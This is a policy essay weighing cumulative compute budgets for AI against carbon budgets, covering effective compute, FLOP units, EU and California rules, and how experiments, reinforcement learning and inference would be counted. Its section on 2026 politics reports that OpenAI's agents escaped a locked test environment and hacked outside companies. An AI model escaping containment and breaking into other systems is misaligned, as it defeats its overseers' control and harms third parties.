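# Cumulative compute budgets for AI, modeled on carbon budgets

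## What a compute budget is and who has proposed something like it

A cumulative compute budget is a fixed total of computation that a state or firm may use for artificial intelligence over its lifetime, or over some long period. The holder may use it quickly or slowly, on one enormous system or hundreds of modest ones, but must stop once it runs out. The idea is modeled on the carbon budget of climate policy, which is the amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit with a stated chance of staying below a temperature limit. Carbon budgets make sense because warming roughly follows the sum of all past emissions, but it is much less clear that the dangers of AI follow the sum of all past computation. No jurisdiction has a lifetime compute budget, and no treaty contains one.

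The AI industry uses "compute budget" more loosely, to mean the computation a developer can afford. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase this way when it describes how leading AI development came to depend on large budgets and large clusters of chips. In the regulatory sense, a budget is a ceiling, and it matters only for a holder that could afford to exceed it.

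### Compute and its units

Here, compute means the amount of calculation that chips do to build or run AI systems. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. Large AI systems need so many operations that people write the count in powers of ten, where 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. FLOP measure total calculation and are easy to confuse with operations per second, which measure a chip's speed.

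Most of this work runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, and on similar chips now designed for AI. GPUs were originally built to draw images. Sastry and colleagues trace the current era of AI to about 2010–2012, when researchers started training AI systems on GPUs. A GPU-hour is one such chip running for one hour.

Converting GPU-hours, which measure chip time, into FLOP, which measure arithmetic operations, requires an assumption about how much of a chip's top speed engineers get out of it in practice. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a top speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second. If engineers get 40 percent of that speed, one GPU-hour yields 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP. A firm that runs 10,000 H100s for 100 days uses 24 million GPU-hours, which yield about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent of top speed and about 5.2 × 10^25 at 60 percent.

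Sastry and colleagues give the standard case for regulating compute. AI systems are built from data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms, like finished models, are easy to copy and hard to withhold, but chips are physical objects that a regulator can deny to a particular user. Large clusters are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of power. A handful of companies control key steps in making the chips. The paper also describes computing power as easy to measure, report and verify. A cumulative budget depends on that last claim more than any other rule does, because a gap in one year's records makes every later total unreliable. The paper lists weaknesses too, including that better algorithms reduce the compute a given ability requires and that some narrow systems could be dangerous without using much compute.

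### Training, experiments and inference

Developers use compute in three main ways: training, experiments and inference. In training, a computer works through vast amounts of text, images or practice problems and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Sastry and colleagues call training the most compute-intensive part of development. Experiments are trial runs that test whether a new algorithm or mix of data works before researchers commit to a full-size run. Inference means running a finished model, for example when a chatbot answers a question. One answer takes very little compute, but a developer can run many copies of a model at once for months or years.

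These uses have become harder to separate. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, describe models that improve by producing their own training material. The model attempts a problem, a checking program or a second model grades the attempt, and the grade is used in further training. Much of the compute in such a training run goes into running the model. These models also give better answers when they compute for longer before replying, so extra inference can partly substitute for extra training. A laboratory can also use a finished model for its own research, which is technically inference but serves a research purpose. Some policy writers therefore classify compute by its purpose. Capabilities compute is compute used to make AI systems more capable, rather than to serve customers or do safety work.

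### Software progress and effective compute

The amount of compute that a given ability requires does not stay fixed. Software progress is the name for improvements in algorithms, data and training methods that yield the same capability from less compute. To put hardware and software on one scale, a report on the speed of AI development from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses the term effective compute:

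effective compute = software × physical compute

The software factor is 1 at a chosen starting date and rises as methods improve. In the report's example, one FLOP of training with 2025 software may be worth ten FLOP with 2020 software.

Suppose a firm trains a model today with 10^26 FLOP and software quality doubles every year, roughly the pace the report gave for its time. After three years the software factor is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A new run of 10^26 FLOP would then equal 8 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, measured against today's software. By then, a competitor could match today's model with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, an eighth of the original amount.

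The report breaks physical compute down further, into the money a developer spends and the number of FLOP each dollar buys. Effective compute can therefore grow through more spending, cheaper chips or better software. A compute budget caps the combined effect of the first two but doesn't limit software improvements, which causes much of the difficulty in designing one.

Effective compute rests on a rather strong assumption. It treats every advance in method as if it were extra compute, which implies that enough FLOP would have produced today's abilities with older methods. The report lists this assumption among its notable limitations. Some new methods may allow abilities that no amount of compute would have produced with older ones, and in those cases a single multiplier understates the change.

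### Limits on one run, on hardware and on the running total

A per-run limit caps the compute, measured in FLOP, that can be used to train any one model. Like a speed limit, which applies to each trip separately, it does not restrict the number of training runs or the number of developers doing them.

A hardware limit caps the quantity of AI chips that can exist or that factories may produce. Because chips differ in computing power, analysts usually add them up as H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work. A hardware limit restricts how much computing can be done in a day, but the chips can do that much every day until they wear out.

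A compute budget counts every FLOP the holder has used since the count began, like a tally of all the fuel a fleet has ever burned. A yearly cap resets to zero each January, but a lifetime budget never resets.

Let r(t) be the rate, in FLOP per second, at which a holder computes at time t. A hardware limit caps r, a compute budget caps the integral of r from the starting date onward, and a per-run limit caps the part of that integral that goes into one model.

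A hypothetical firm illustrates the difference. It owns 100,000 H100-equivalents and runs them all year at 40 percent of 10^15 operations a second each, which gives about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP a year. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes the whole fleet 29 days, so the firm can finish 12 a year. It buys no more chips and never trains a larger model, but software doubles in quality every year.

| Year | Largest single run (FLOP) | Chips (H100-equivalents) | Running total at year's end (FLOP) | Effective compute of the largest run (in year-1 FLOP) |
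|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^26 | 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 10^26 | 100,000 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 10^26 | 100,000 | 3.8 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 10^26 | 100,000 | 5.0 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^26 |

This firm could continue like this indefinitely under a per-run limit of 10^26 FLOP and a hardware limit of 100,000 chips, but it would use up a compute budget of 5 × 10^27 FLOP in the last weeks of the fourth year. None of the three limits measures the quantity in the right-hand column, which comes closest to what most people worry about.

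### The nearest existing proposals

Several proposals resemble a lifetime compute budget but don't limit cumulative compute. Under one, a regulator would issue permits for each year's compute and let firms trade them. Draft treaties on advanced AI would cap the compute of any single training run, and other proposals would cap the number of AI chips that factories make. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes shrinking the share of compute used for research by requiring companies to devote, for instance, 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and 25 percent to safety work that they publish. Sastry and colleagues list twelve ways governments could use compute to govern AI, including an international chip registry, mandatory reports on training compute and physical limits on the links between chips, but none is a limit on cumulative compute.

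Wiesner and colleagues use the phrase "compute budgets" in something like the regulatory sense, in a paper about energy. They note that between 2010 and 2018 the world's data centers did 550 percent more computation with only about 6 percent more electricity, because chips and buildings became more efficient and demand for each new service eventually levelled off. They don't expect demand to level off for AI models that reason at length, since more compute keeps improving the answers, so they expect developers to use any efficiency gains to run more computation. This is the rebound effect that the economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865, when better steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Wiesner and colleagues therefore recommend taxes or absolute caps on resource use, and they mention "personal and institutional" compute budgets as one possible form of cap.

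They give the idea a single sentence, with no amount, no period and no rule for sharing out the budget. They point out that a cap on a resource works by definition, because total use cannot exceed it. This reasoning holds for electricity, where the use itself does the damage. It is weaker for concerns about what AI systems can do, because a cap on compute restricts one ingredient of capability while software progress continues.

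### Why the question is live in 2026

Limits on the pace of AI became a mainstream political subject in the summer of 2026. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signers by July 29 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). It asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further on September 12. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that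 companies must slow the improvement of their models, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, then common limits among companies in democracies, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Within nine hours Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had publicly backed him (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

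President Trump rejected the call the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States leads China and that "whoever wins with AI wins", and he blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not materialise (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Amodei is also concerned about China. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, since Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would include "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and repeated that stopping or pausing AI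 development is neither feasible nor desirable. A lifetime compute budget is hard to reconcile with that position, because a firm that had used up its total would have to stop.

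## Testing whether a running total is the right thing to limit

Climate scientists can give a single figure for the carbon dioxide that humanity may still emit because the warming it causes is close to proportional to the total ever emitted. A tonne causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, and a tonne from 1950 matters about as much today as one from last week. A lifetime total for compute would need a similarly regular relationship between the total and its effects, and that relationship holds only partly for compute.

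### Why a total works for carbon dioxide

Until 2009, most climate targets concerned yearly emissions or the concentration of gases in the air. Two papers in the same issue of *Nature* that year made the case for considering total emissions instead. In *Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne*, Myles Allen and colleagues calculated that emitting a total of one trillion tonnes of carbon (about 3.7 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide) would most likely cause a peak warming of 2 °C. People had already emitted about half that amount. In *Greenhouse-gas emission targets for limiting global warming to 2 °C*, Malte Meinshausen and colleagues found that emitting 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2050 would carry a 25 percent chance of exceeding 2 °C, and 1,440 billion tonnes a 50 percent chance.

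Scientists call the ratio of warming to total emissions the transient climate response to cumulative emissions, or TCRE:

warming from carbon dioxide ≈ TCRE × total carbon dioxide emitted

In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, put TCRE at 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C.

Warming is roughly proportional to total carbon dioxide emissions because several effects happen to offset each other. Each tonne added to the air traps less heat than the one before, but the oceans and land also absorb a smaller share of each new tonne emitted. After emissions stop, the oceans keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which cools the surface, but they also take up less and less heat, which warms it by about as much. Temperature therefore stays roughly level for decades or longer.

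### What remains for 1.5 °C

Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, estimate the remaining carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5 °C, counted from the start of 2026. Human activity had warmed the planet by an average of 1.24 °C over 2016–2025, and they expect pollutants other than carbon dioxide to add 0.10 °C. That leaves 0.16 °C for carbon dioxide, which at 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes allows about 360 billion tonnes from the middle of that decade. Emissions since then used up 213 billion tonnes, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost take another 7 billion. These rounded inputs leave about 140 billion tonnes, compared with the published estimate of 130 billion.

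That amount gives only a 50 percent chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Forster and colleagues put the budget at 80 billion tonnes for a 67 percent chance, 30 billion for 83 percent, and 10 billion for 90 percent, which is less than three months of emissions at the 2025 rate. These probabilities account only for uncertainty about TCRE.

The newest estimate, from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), is 150 billion tonnes, or less than four years of emissions at the current rate. The project, a research network that tallies global emissions every year, gave no odds when it published the figure in November, but its previous edition used a 50 percent chance, according to Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026). For the budget from January 2026, the project had estimated 170 billion tonnes and Forster and colleagues 130 billion, so the higher new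 figure doesn't mean that the budget has grown since they made their estimate.

The physics behind carbon budgets is solid, but the figures are imprecise. Scientists revise all of them every year, and not only to subtract new emissions. The estimate by Forster and colleagues was also 130 billion tonnes a year earlier, although the world emitted about 42 billion tonnes in between. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) attributes this to a reassessment that found a smaller rise in human-caused warming than scientists had expected. The budget also depends on assumptions about other pollutants, such as that methane emissions will fall by about half between 2020 and 2050. Depending on how well those cuts go, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, which is more than the whole remaining budget for 1.5 °C.

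### Methane as the counterexample

Methane made up about a sixth of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2024, on the usual scale for comparing gases, yet nobody gives it a lifetime budget like the one for carbon dioxide. It breaks down in the air after about twelve years on average. If the world emits a steady amount each year, the stock in the air climbs until breakdown matches new emissions, then levels off at roughly twelve years' worth. Fifty years of steady emissions therefore leave almost the same stock as five hundred. Because the stock depends on the recent rate of emissions, a yearly limit suits methane better than a lifetime total.

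Setting the two gases side by side gives four tests for any proposed total.

| Test | Carbon dioxide | Methane |
|---|---|---|
| Does the harm follow the total? | Yes, almost in proportion | No, it follows recent emissions |
| Does timing matter? | Hardly | Yes, the gas from old emissions has mostly gone |
| Does it matter who emits? | No | No |
| Does the effect persist? | For centuries | Mostly for a few decades |

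### Does the harm follow the total?

The best evidence linking compute to danger concerns single models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) base their case for regulating compute on scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between a model's training compute and its error. More training compute lowers error, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong aims. People also use more capable models more widely, which increases the harm from any failure.

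This argument doesn't involve a developer's running total. If one firm trains a single model with 10^26 FLOP and another uses the same methods to train ten models with 10^25 FLOP each, both have used the same total compute, but the first firm has the more capable model. Ten small power stations, by contrast, warm the planet as much as one large station with the same total emissions.

Heim and Koessler objected to adding up even the compute used for a single model. They wanted regulators to count only pre-training, the large initial run, and to leave out later fine-tuning, because the scaling laws described pre-training alone and fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act instead counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data together. The narrower count is harder to defend now that developers put far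 more compute into the later stages. Early in that shift, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that companies were getting new capabilities from models that reason at length when they answer, and that laws based on the size of pre-training runs would miss this. One advantage of a total is that it would at least include compute used at any stage.

Some harms do grow with compute use. Electricity consumption is the clearest case, and damage done by AI agents may be another, since more compute lets more copies run for longer. But the number of agents working on a given day depends on how fast the firm is computing that day, not on its running total.

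Heim and Koessler also recommend compute thresholds as a first filter for identifying models for regulators to examine. They think compute alone should generally not decide which safeguards a developer must adopt, because some large models are harmless and some small ones are not. If a threshold flags a harmless model, the developer loses some time to a review, whereas a lifetime budget, once used up, stops its holder from computing at all. Mistakes about which compute is dangerous therefore do much more harm under a budget, so the case for thresholds doesn't automatically apply to budgets.

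### Does timing matter?

Let c(t) be the compute a holder spends in year t, and let A(t) be the software factor in that year. The holder's cumulative effective compute by year T is

E(T) = A(1)·c(1) + A(2)·c(2) + … + A(T)·c(T)

A compute budget caps c(1) + c(2) + … + c(T). That sum is proportional to E(T) for every possible schedule only if A stays constant. A carbon budget doesn't need A(t) because a tonne emitted in 2035 warms the planet about as much as a tonne emitted today, but a FLOP in 2035 will accomplish more than a FLOP today.

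The firm in the earlier example has a budget of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and we still assume that software quality doubles every year. The firm can use the whole budget at once, spread it over five years, or wait. For comparison, the middle column shows a country emitting 100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide on the same three schedules.

| Schedule | Warming from 100 billion tonnes | Effective compute from 5 × 10^27 FLOP (in year-1 FLOP) |
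|---|---|---|
| All in year 1 | 0.045 °C | 5 × 10^27 |
| Evenly over five years | 0.045 °C | 3.1 × 10^28 |
| All in year 5 | 0.045 °C | 8 × 10^28 |

The patient firm gets sixteen times as much effective compute from the same budget as the hasty one. In general, if software never gets worse, a holder with B FLOP can reach at most A(T) × B of effective compute by year T, and reaches that maximum by saving the whole budget until then. The maximum rises as fast as software improves, so a fixed budget in FLOP sets no fixed limit on effective compute. The sum E(T) is also only a rough guide to danger, because it doesn't reflect the advantage of one large run over many small ones.

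Compute used earlier can be more dangerous in some ways than compute used later. Heim and Koessler list society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents as one factor that should move a compute threshold, and that ability may improve. If a model could break into most company networks in 2027, those networks might be better defended by 2032. Early compute can also raise A(t) for every later year if it goes into research. Both effects are reasons for a regulator to worry about early compute, while the software factor is a reason to worry about late compute. A plain total treats every date alike, which is right for carbon but hard to defend for AI compute.

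### Does it matter who spends?

Winds mix carbon dioxide through the whole atmosphere, so it makes no physical difference who emits it, but it matters a lot who uses compute. Leading laboratories keep their best methods private, so each holder has its own software factor. If one firm's software is four times as good as another's, the same allowance gives it four times the effective compute. Holders also differ in how carefully they test and secure their models, and in what they want to do with them. A university using 10^25 FLOP for weather forecasting and a company using it for automated hacking would use up the same amount of their budgets.

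*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph's essay for the World Economic Forum, proposes tradable permits for the compute used in high-stakes training runs, with a multiplier set by independent evaluations. A developer would need fewer permits per unit of compute if it showed stronger safeguards, and more if it was careless. Europe's carbon market has no such multiplier and requires every covered plant to hand in one allowance per tonne emitted.

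The multiplier may well be good policy, but it weakens Christoph's main argument for targeting compute. He prefers compute to capabilities because judging what a model can do is subjective, while anyone with access to the records can count FLOP. Evaluators would have to make those same subjective judgements to set the multiplier. If they set it badly, the total would be unreliable even if the FLOP were counted precisely.

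### Does the effect persist?

Some of what compute produces lasts indefinitely. A trained model's weights are a file that its owner can still run years later. Published methods remain available, and staff take what they learned from failed experiments to their next employer. Other effects fade. Chips wear out or fall behind newer ones within several years, and most answers to customers' questions produce no lasting gain in capability. Models also become obsolete as better ones overtake them.

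A model keeps its abilities as it becomes obsolete. A 2026 model that can help a novice carry out a cyberattack will be just as able to do so in 2036, even if nobody pays to use it by then. But it falls behind newer models, in a pattern much like methane's decay in the atmosphere. Suppose that a firm uses the same amount of compute, c, every year and that software doubles in efficiency each year. With this year's software, the firm could redo this year's work with c, last year's with half of c, the year before's with a quarter of c, and so on. However long it has been operating, it could repeat all its work with less than 2c, or two years' worth of compute. Past compute, measured by how much would be needed to replace it today, has a half-life equal to the time software takes to double in efficiency.

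Whether a running total is the right limit depends on what a regulator fears. If the concern is one company's lead over its rivals, a yearly limit fits better because old compute counts for less and less. If the concern is a growing stock of dangerous models and methods, a running total makes more sense. Even then, the total that matters covers only what developers have trained and kept, which is much narrower than all the FLOP they have ever used.

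Compute budgets also have no equivalent of carbon removal. Forster and colleagues note that removing carbon dioxide from the air should roughly reverse the warming from a small overshoot, though less reliably for a large one. A firm that exceeds its compute budget could delete the resulting model, but this helps only if no copies have escaped, and it can't erase what the firm's researchers learned. Enforcers would therefore have to prevent firms from exceeding their budgets in the first place.

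### Counting an input because it is countable

Advocates of permits know that compute is only loosely linked to harm. Christoph concedes that "Compute is not harm" and sees permits as one layer of regulation alongside evaluations and incident reports. He argues that regulators could check compute much as they check emissions from a smokestack, because data centres already meter, log and bill it, and cloud companies track it to the GPU-hour. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when there is no finished model to test.

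The objection alone doesn't rule out limiting a total, because limiting an input is sound when the input leads to harm at a stable rate. Carbon dioxide isn't itself the harm, but it causes harmful warming at a known and stable rate, so regulators limit it. They often calculate emissions from the fuel a plant burns, since a tonne of a given fuel releases a nearly fixed amount of carbon dioxide.

The capability gained per FLOP changes over time. The IPCC's likely range for TCRE, the warming per tonne of CO2 emitted, spans a factor of about 2.3, but TCRE itself stays roughly constant while scientists narrow that range. If software quality doubles every year, the capability gained per FLOP grows by the same factor in about 15 months and keeps growing.

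Measurability also supports any other rule written in FLOP, including a limit on single training runs or a yearly cap. Christoph proposes a cap for a given period, with no lifetime total. To make a total track capability, a regulator would have to count effective compute, which means estimating A(t) for each holder. Heim and Koessler agree that effective compute is the better proxy for risk but judge it much harder to measure. A data centre's logs record how many chips ran and for how long, but not how good the software was.

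## Choosing the unit and deciding which uses count

Because effective compute is so hard to measure, a workable budget has to count physical computation. Its designer must then pick a unit and decide which uses of compute count toward the budget. The second choice matters more. Changing the unit might change how long a budget lasts by a factor of three, but a budget that lasts ten years when every use counts could last more than 150 years if the regulator counted only final training runs.

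Consider a baseline firm that runs 100,000 H100-equivalents all year. Each has a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and the firm's engineers get half of that in practice, a little better than the 40 percent in the earlier example. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the firm uses

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP a year

This is a modest fleet by 2026 standards. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, the firm pays about $1.75 billion a year for its chips. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

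### Four candidate units

Existing compute thresholds are in FLOP or something close to it, and a budget in the same unit would be easy to compare with the size of a training run. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two ways to estimate the number. The hardware method is the calculation above, which starts from the chips and their running time. The parameter method works from the model itself. For an ordinary language model, a standard approximation is

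training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. A model with 5 × 10^11 parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would occupy the baseline firm's whole fleet for two weeks. The parameter method works only for a known model and a known quantity of data. For the thousands of small jobs that a laboratory runs in a year, the hardware method is the only practical one.

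Counting FLOP is complicated because operations differ in size. Chips can store numbers in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and using fewer bits makes them faster but less precise. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. A firm that trains in 8-bit arithmetic but calculates its use from its chips' 16-bit top speed would halve its reported total. If the regulator counts every operation correctly, a firm with plenty of chips and few allowances would have an incentive to go back to 16-bit numbers, because each operation would use the same allowance and do more useful work.

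A compute budget could weight each operation by its number of bits. American export controls already rate chips by multiplying speed by bit length, which gives the H100 the same score for 8-bit and 16-bit operations. The budget also has to cover integer arithmetic, since companies often run trained models on 8-bit or 4-bit integers. California's law on advanced AI refers to "integer or floating-point operations", but the European Union's threshold mentions only floating-point ones, so a budget with the European wording would not count integer arithmetic.

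GPU-hours avoid these problems because the log needs only the number of chips and the time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, starts from GPU-hours for this reason. It would require each company to keep a database of every job it runs, with the type of chip, the user and the time. But an hour on a new chip can provide as much compute as several hours on an old one, so a budget in plain GPU-hours would reward companies for replacing their chips as fast as they could.

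Dean and Larsen therefore convert the hours into H100-equivalents. The conversion depends on which feature of the chips the regulator compares. Nvidia's H20, a cut-down chip designed for sale in China, has about 15 percent of the H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but its memory is faster. Generating text often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so if the regulator compared arithmetic speed, an H20 could do nearly the work of an H100 on some tasks while using about a seventh as much of a firm's budget. Dean and Larsen ask companies to publish their conversion ratios with every disclosure.

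An energy budget could be checked against the electricity company's meter, which doesn't depend on the firm's own logs. But chips keep getting more efficient, so the same budget allows more computing over time without anyone deciding that it should. Wiesner and colleagues' figures for data centres imply that each kilowatt-hour did about six times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010. The meter also counts electricity used for cooling, so a firm in Norway would get more computation from the same budget than one in Texas.

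Two hypothetical changes to the baseline firm show how far the units diverge. In the first, it replaces every chip with one that is three times as fast and draws one and a half times the power. In the second, it keeps its chips, and its engineers raise the chips' working speed from half to three quarters of the maximum. An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load. The last row assumes that all chips run at full load throughout, and it leaves out cooling.

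| Unit | Baseline year | With faster chips | With better use of the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 1.6 × 10^27 | 4.7 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^27 |
| GPU-hours | 876 million | 876 million | 876 million |
| H100-equivalent-hours | 876 million | 2.6 billion | 876 million |
| Electricity (gigawatt-hours) | 613 | 920 | 613 |

Only FLOP reflects both changes, but it is also the only unit that requires an estimate of working speed, the easiest number in the calculation to dispute. A sensible compromise would be to log H100-equivalent-hours and convert them into FLOP at a fixed rate, such as 1.8 × 10^18 per hour, which is about half of top speed. A firm whose chips ran faster than the assumed speed would do more computation than was counted, but at most twice as much, since no chip can exceed its top speed. Converting at top speed would prevent this undercounting but overcount nearly every firm's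 use, which a regulator could offset by making the budget larger.

### How existing law adds up compute

Two laws already require developers to add up compute, but neither requires a total over a firm's lifetime. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as potentially posing systemic risk if the "cumulative amount of computation used for training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model and keep it secure, reduce its risks, and report serious incidents.

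"Cumulative" needs a definition because the usual compute figures are incomplete. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning. The AI Act's preamble uses a broader count. Erben, Negele and colleagues suggest an "inclusionary by default" rule, under which a developer would count all computation that contributes directly to updating the weights of a model it deploys, unless a clear criterion excludes it.

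They acknowledge that they had little information. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was the only maker of reasoning models that had shared details of its training methods or compute, so they relied partly on informal conversations with employees. They say their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. They want the threshold to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models for scrutiny. A rough estimate is good enough for that, but not for a running total.

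California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, unlike the preamble to the European act. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned version as a new model only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

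Both jurisdictions add up compute separately for each model. A model's total stops growing when the developer stops changing it, and the next model trained from scratch starts at zero. In a single year, the baseline firm could train fifteen models just below California's threshold, using nearly 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in total, and none would count as a frontier model.

### Uses that a per-model count misses

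Failed training runs are the simplest case, and a compute budget should probably count them. Suppose a developer abandons a run at 5 × 10^25 FLOP because it is going badly, adjusts the settings and then completes a new run of 10^26. Counting only the completed run would give 10^26, although the developer has used 1.5 × 10^26. The abandoned run also helped the engineers by showing them which settings to avoid. In carbon accounting, a factory's emissions count even if its goods are faulty. Exempting failed runs would also encourage developers to call a run a failure once they had learned what they wanted from it.

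A bigger problem is that the "inclusionary" rule of Erben, Negele and colleagues would leave out most experiments. A laboratory may run thousands of them, and none updates the weights of a deployed model. Leaving them out is reasonable for a threshold that classifies models, but it would be a serious gap in a lifetime budget, because much of software progress comes from experiments. Firms could use unlimited compute on experiments that make each remaining FLOP in their budget more valuable.

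In reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own graded attempts, a budget that counts only the compute used to update the model's weights can miss nearly all of the compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues use the case of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. DeepMind reported 4.9 million practice games, with 1,600 simulations for every move, and 700,000 updates to the weights, each using 2,048 board positions. If a game lasts 200 moves and each simulation runs the network once, the program evaluated about 1.6 × 10^12 positions during play and trained on only 1.4 × 10^9. Training on a position takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as evaluating one, but play still used more than 300 times as much compute as the updates.

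Generating synthetic text for language models can also take more compute than training on it. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it generates, so a model with 10^12 parameters uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate 10^12 tokens. Training a smaller model with 10^11 parameters on that text takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third as much. Training a small model on a large model's output is called distillation. If a developer generates the text itself, the compute used to generate it appears in the developer's own logs, but if it buys the text from another company's model, that compute appears in the seller's logs as ordinary customer use.

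Regulators have the most reason to exempt compute used to answer customers' requests, since this use seldom leaves a lasting gain in capability. It can also be the largest use over a model's life. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that for widely used systems, the compute used to answer requests can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, although "training" there means only the final pre-training run. A full exemption would need an exception for text that somebody later trains on. Dean and Larsen make such an exception for a company's own traffic, and they count customer conversations as research if they feed back into training, even in paraphrase.

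AI agents that work as researchers inside a laboratory span these categories, because they write code, design experiments and start new jobs. An hour of an agent's thinking may set off a thousand hours of experiments. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log which agent started each job, so that the research total includes both the agent's own compute and the compute used by the jobs it starts.

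### Capabilities activities

Counting all compute against the budget would settle all these cases. Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider that option in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* but look for a narrower definition. They aim to restrict the compute that AI companies use to improve AI, through legislation or voluntary commitments. They don't propose a lifetime total, but one would need the same definition. They require that a large cut in the compute the definition covers slow AI progress substantially, that this remain true when companies relabel their work to escape it, and that reasonable experts largely agree on how to classify a given activity.

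They point out that classifying all of an AI company's work as capabilities activity would satisfy all three requirements. They prefer a narrower definition because it would let companies use the rest of their compute to improve safety, and because serving outside customers spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. If the narrower definition proved too hard to apply, they would consider dropping its exemptions for "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development".

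In doubtful cases they would rather count too much than too little, because they think counting work that doesn't speed up AI is a much smaller mistake than exempting work that does. They also think activities that use very little compute can be ignored, whatever their classification.

Dean and Larsen's example of how a company might divide its chip time without any limits helps show why the two mistakes differ. It gives 66 percent to capabilities (including the customer traffic the company trains on) and 4 percent to other research. If the baseline firm divides its time this way and a regulator wrongly counts the other research as well, a budget meant to last ten years runs out about seven months early. If the firm instead gets a quarter of its capabilities work classified as something else, the budget lasts more than 13 years, and the firm does a third more capabilities work over the budget's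 life than the regulator intended. The amount of other research the firm does also limits the first mistake, while a loophole tends to attract more and more work.

The argument is weaker for safety research under a lifetime budget. Since the budget never resets, a wrong charge is permanent, and a firm running low would be tempted to cut work that earns no revenue, which usually means safety. One solution is a separate budget that firms can use only for safety work. A firm could still disguise some capabilities research as safety, but only up to the size of that budget.

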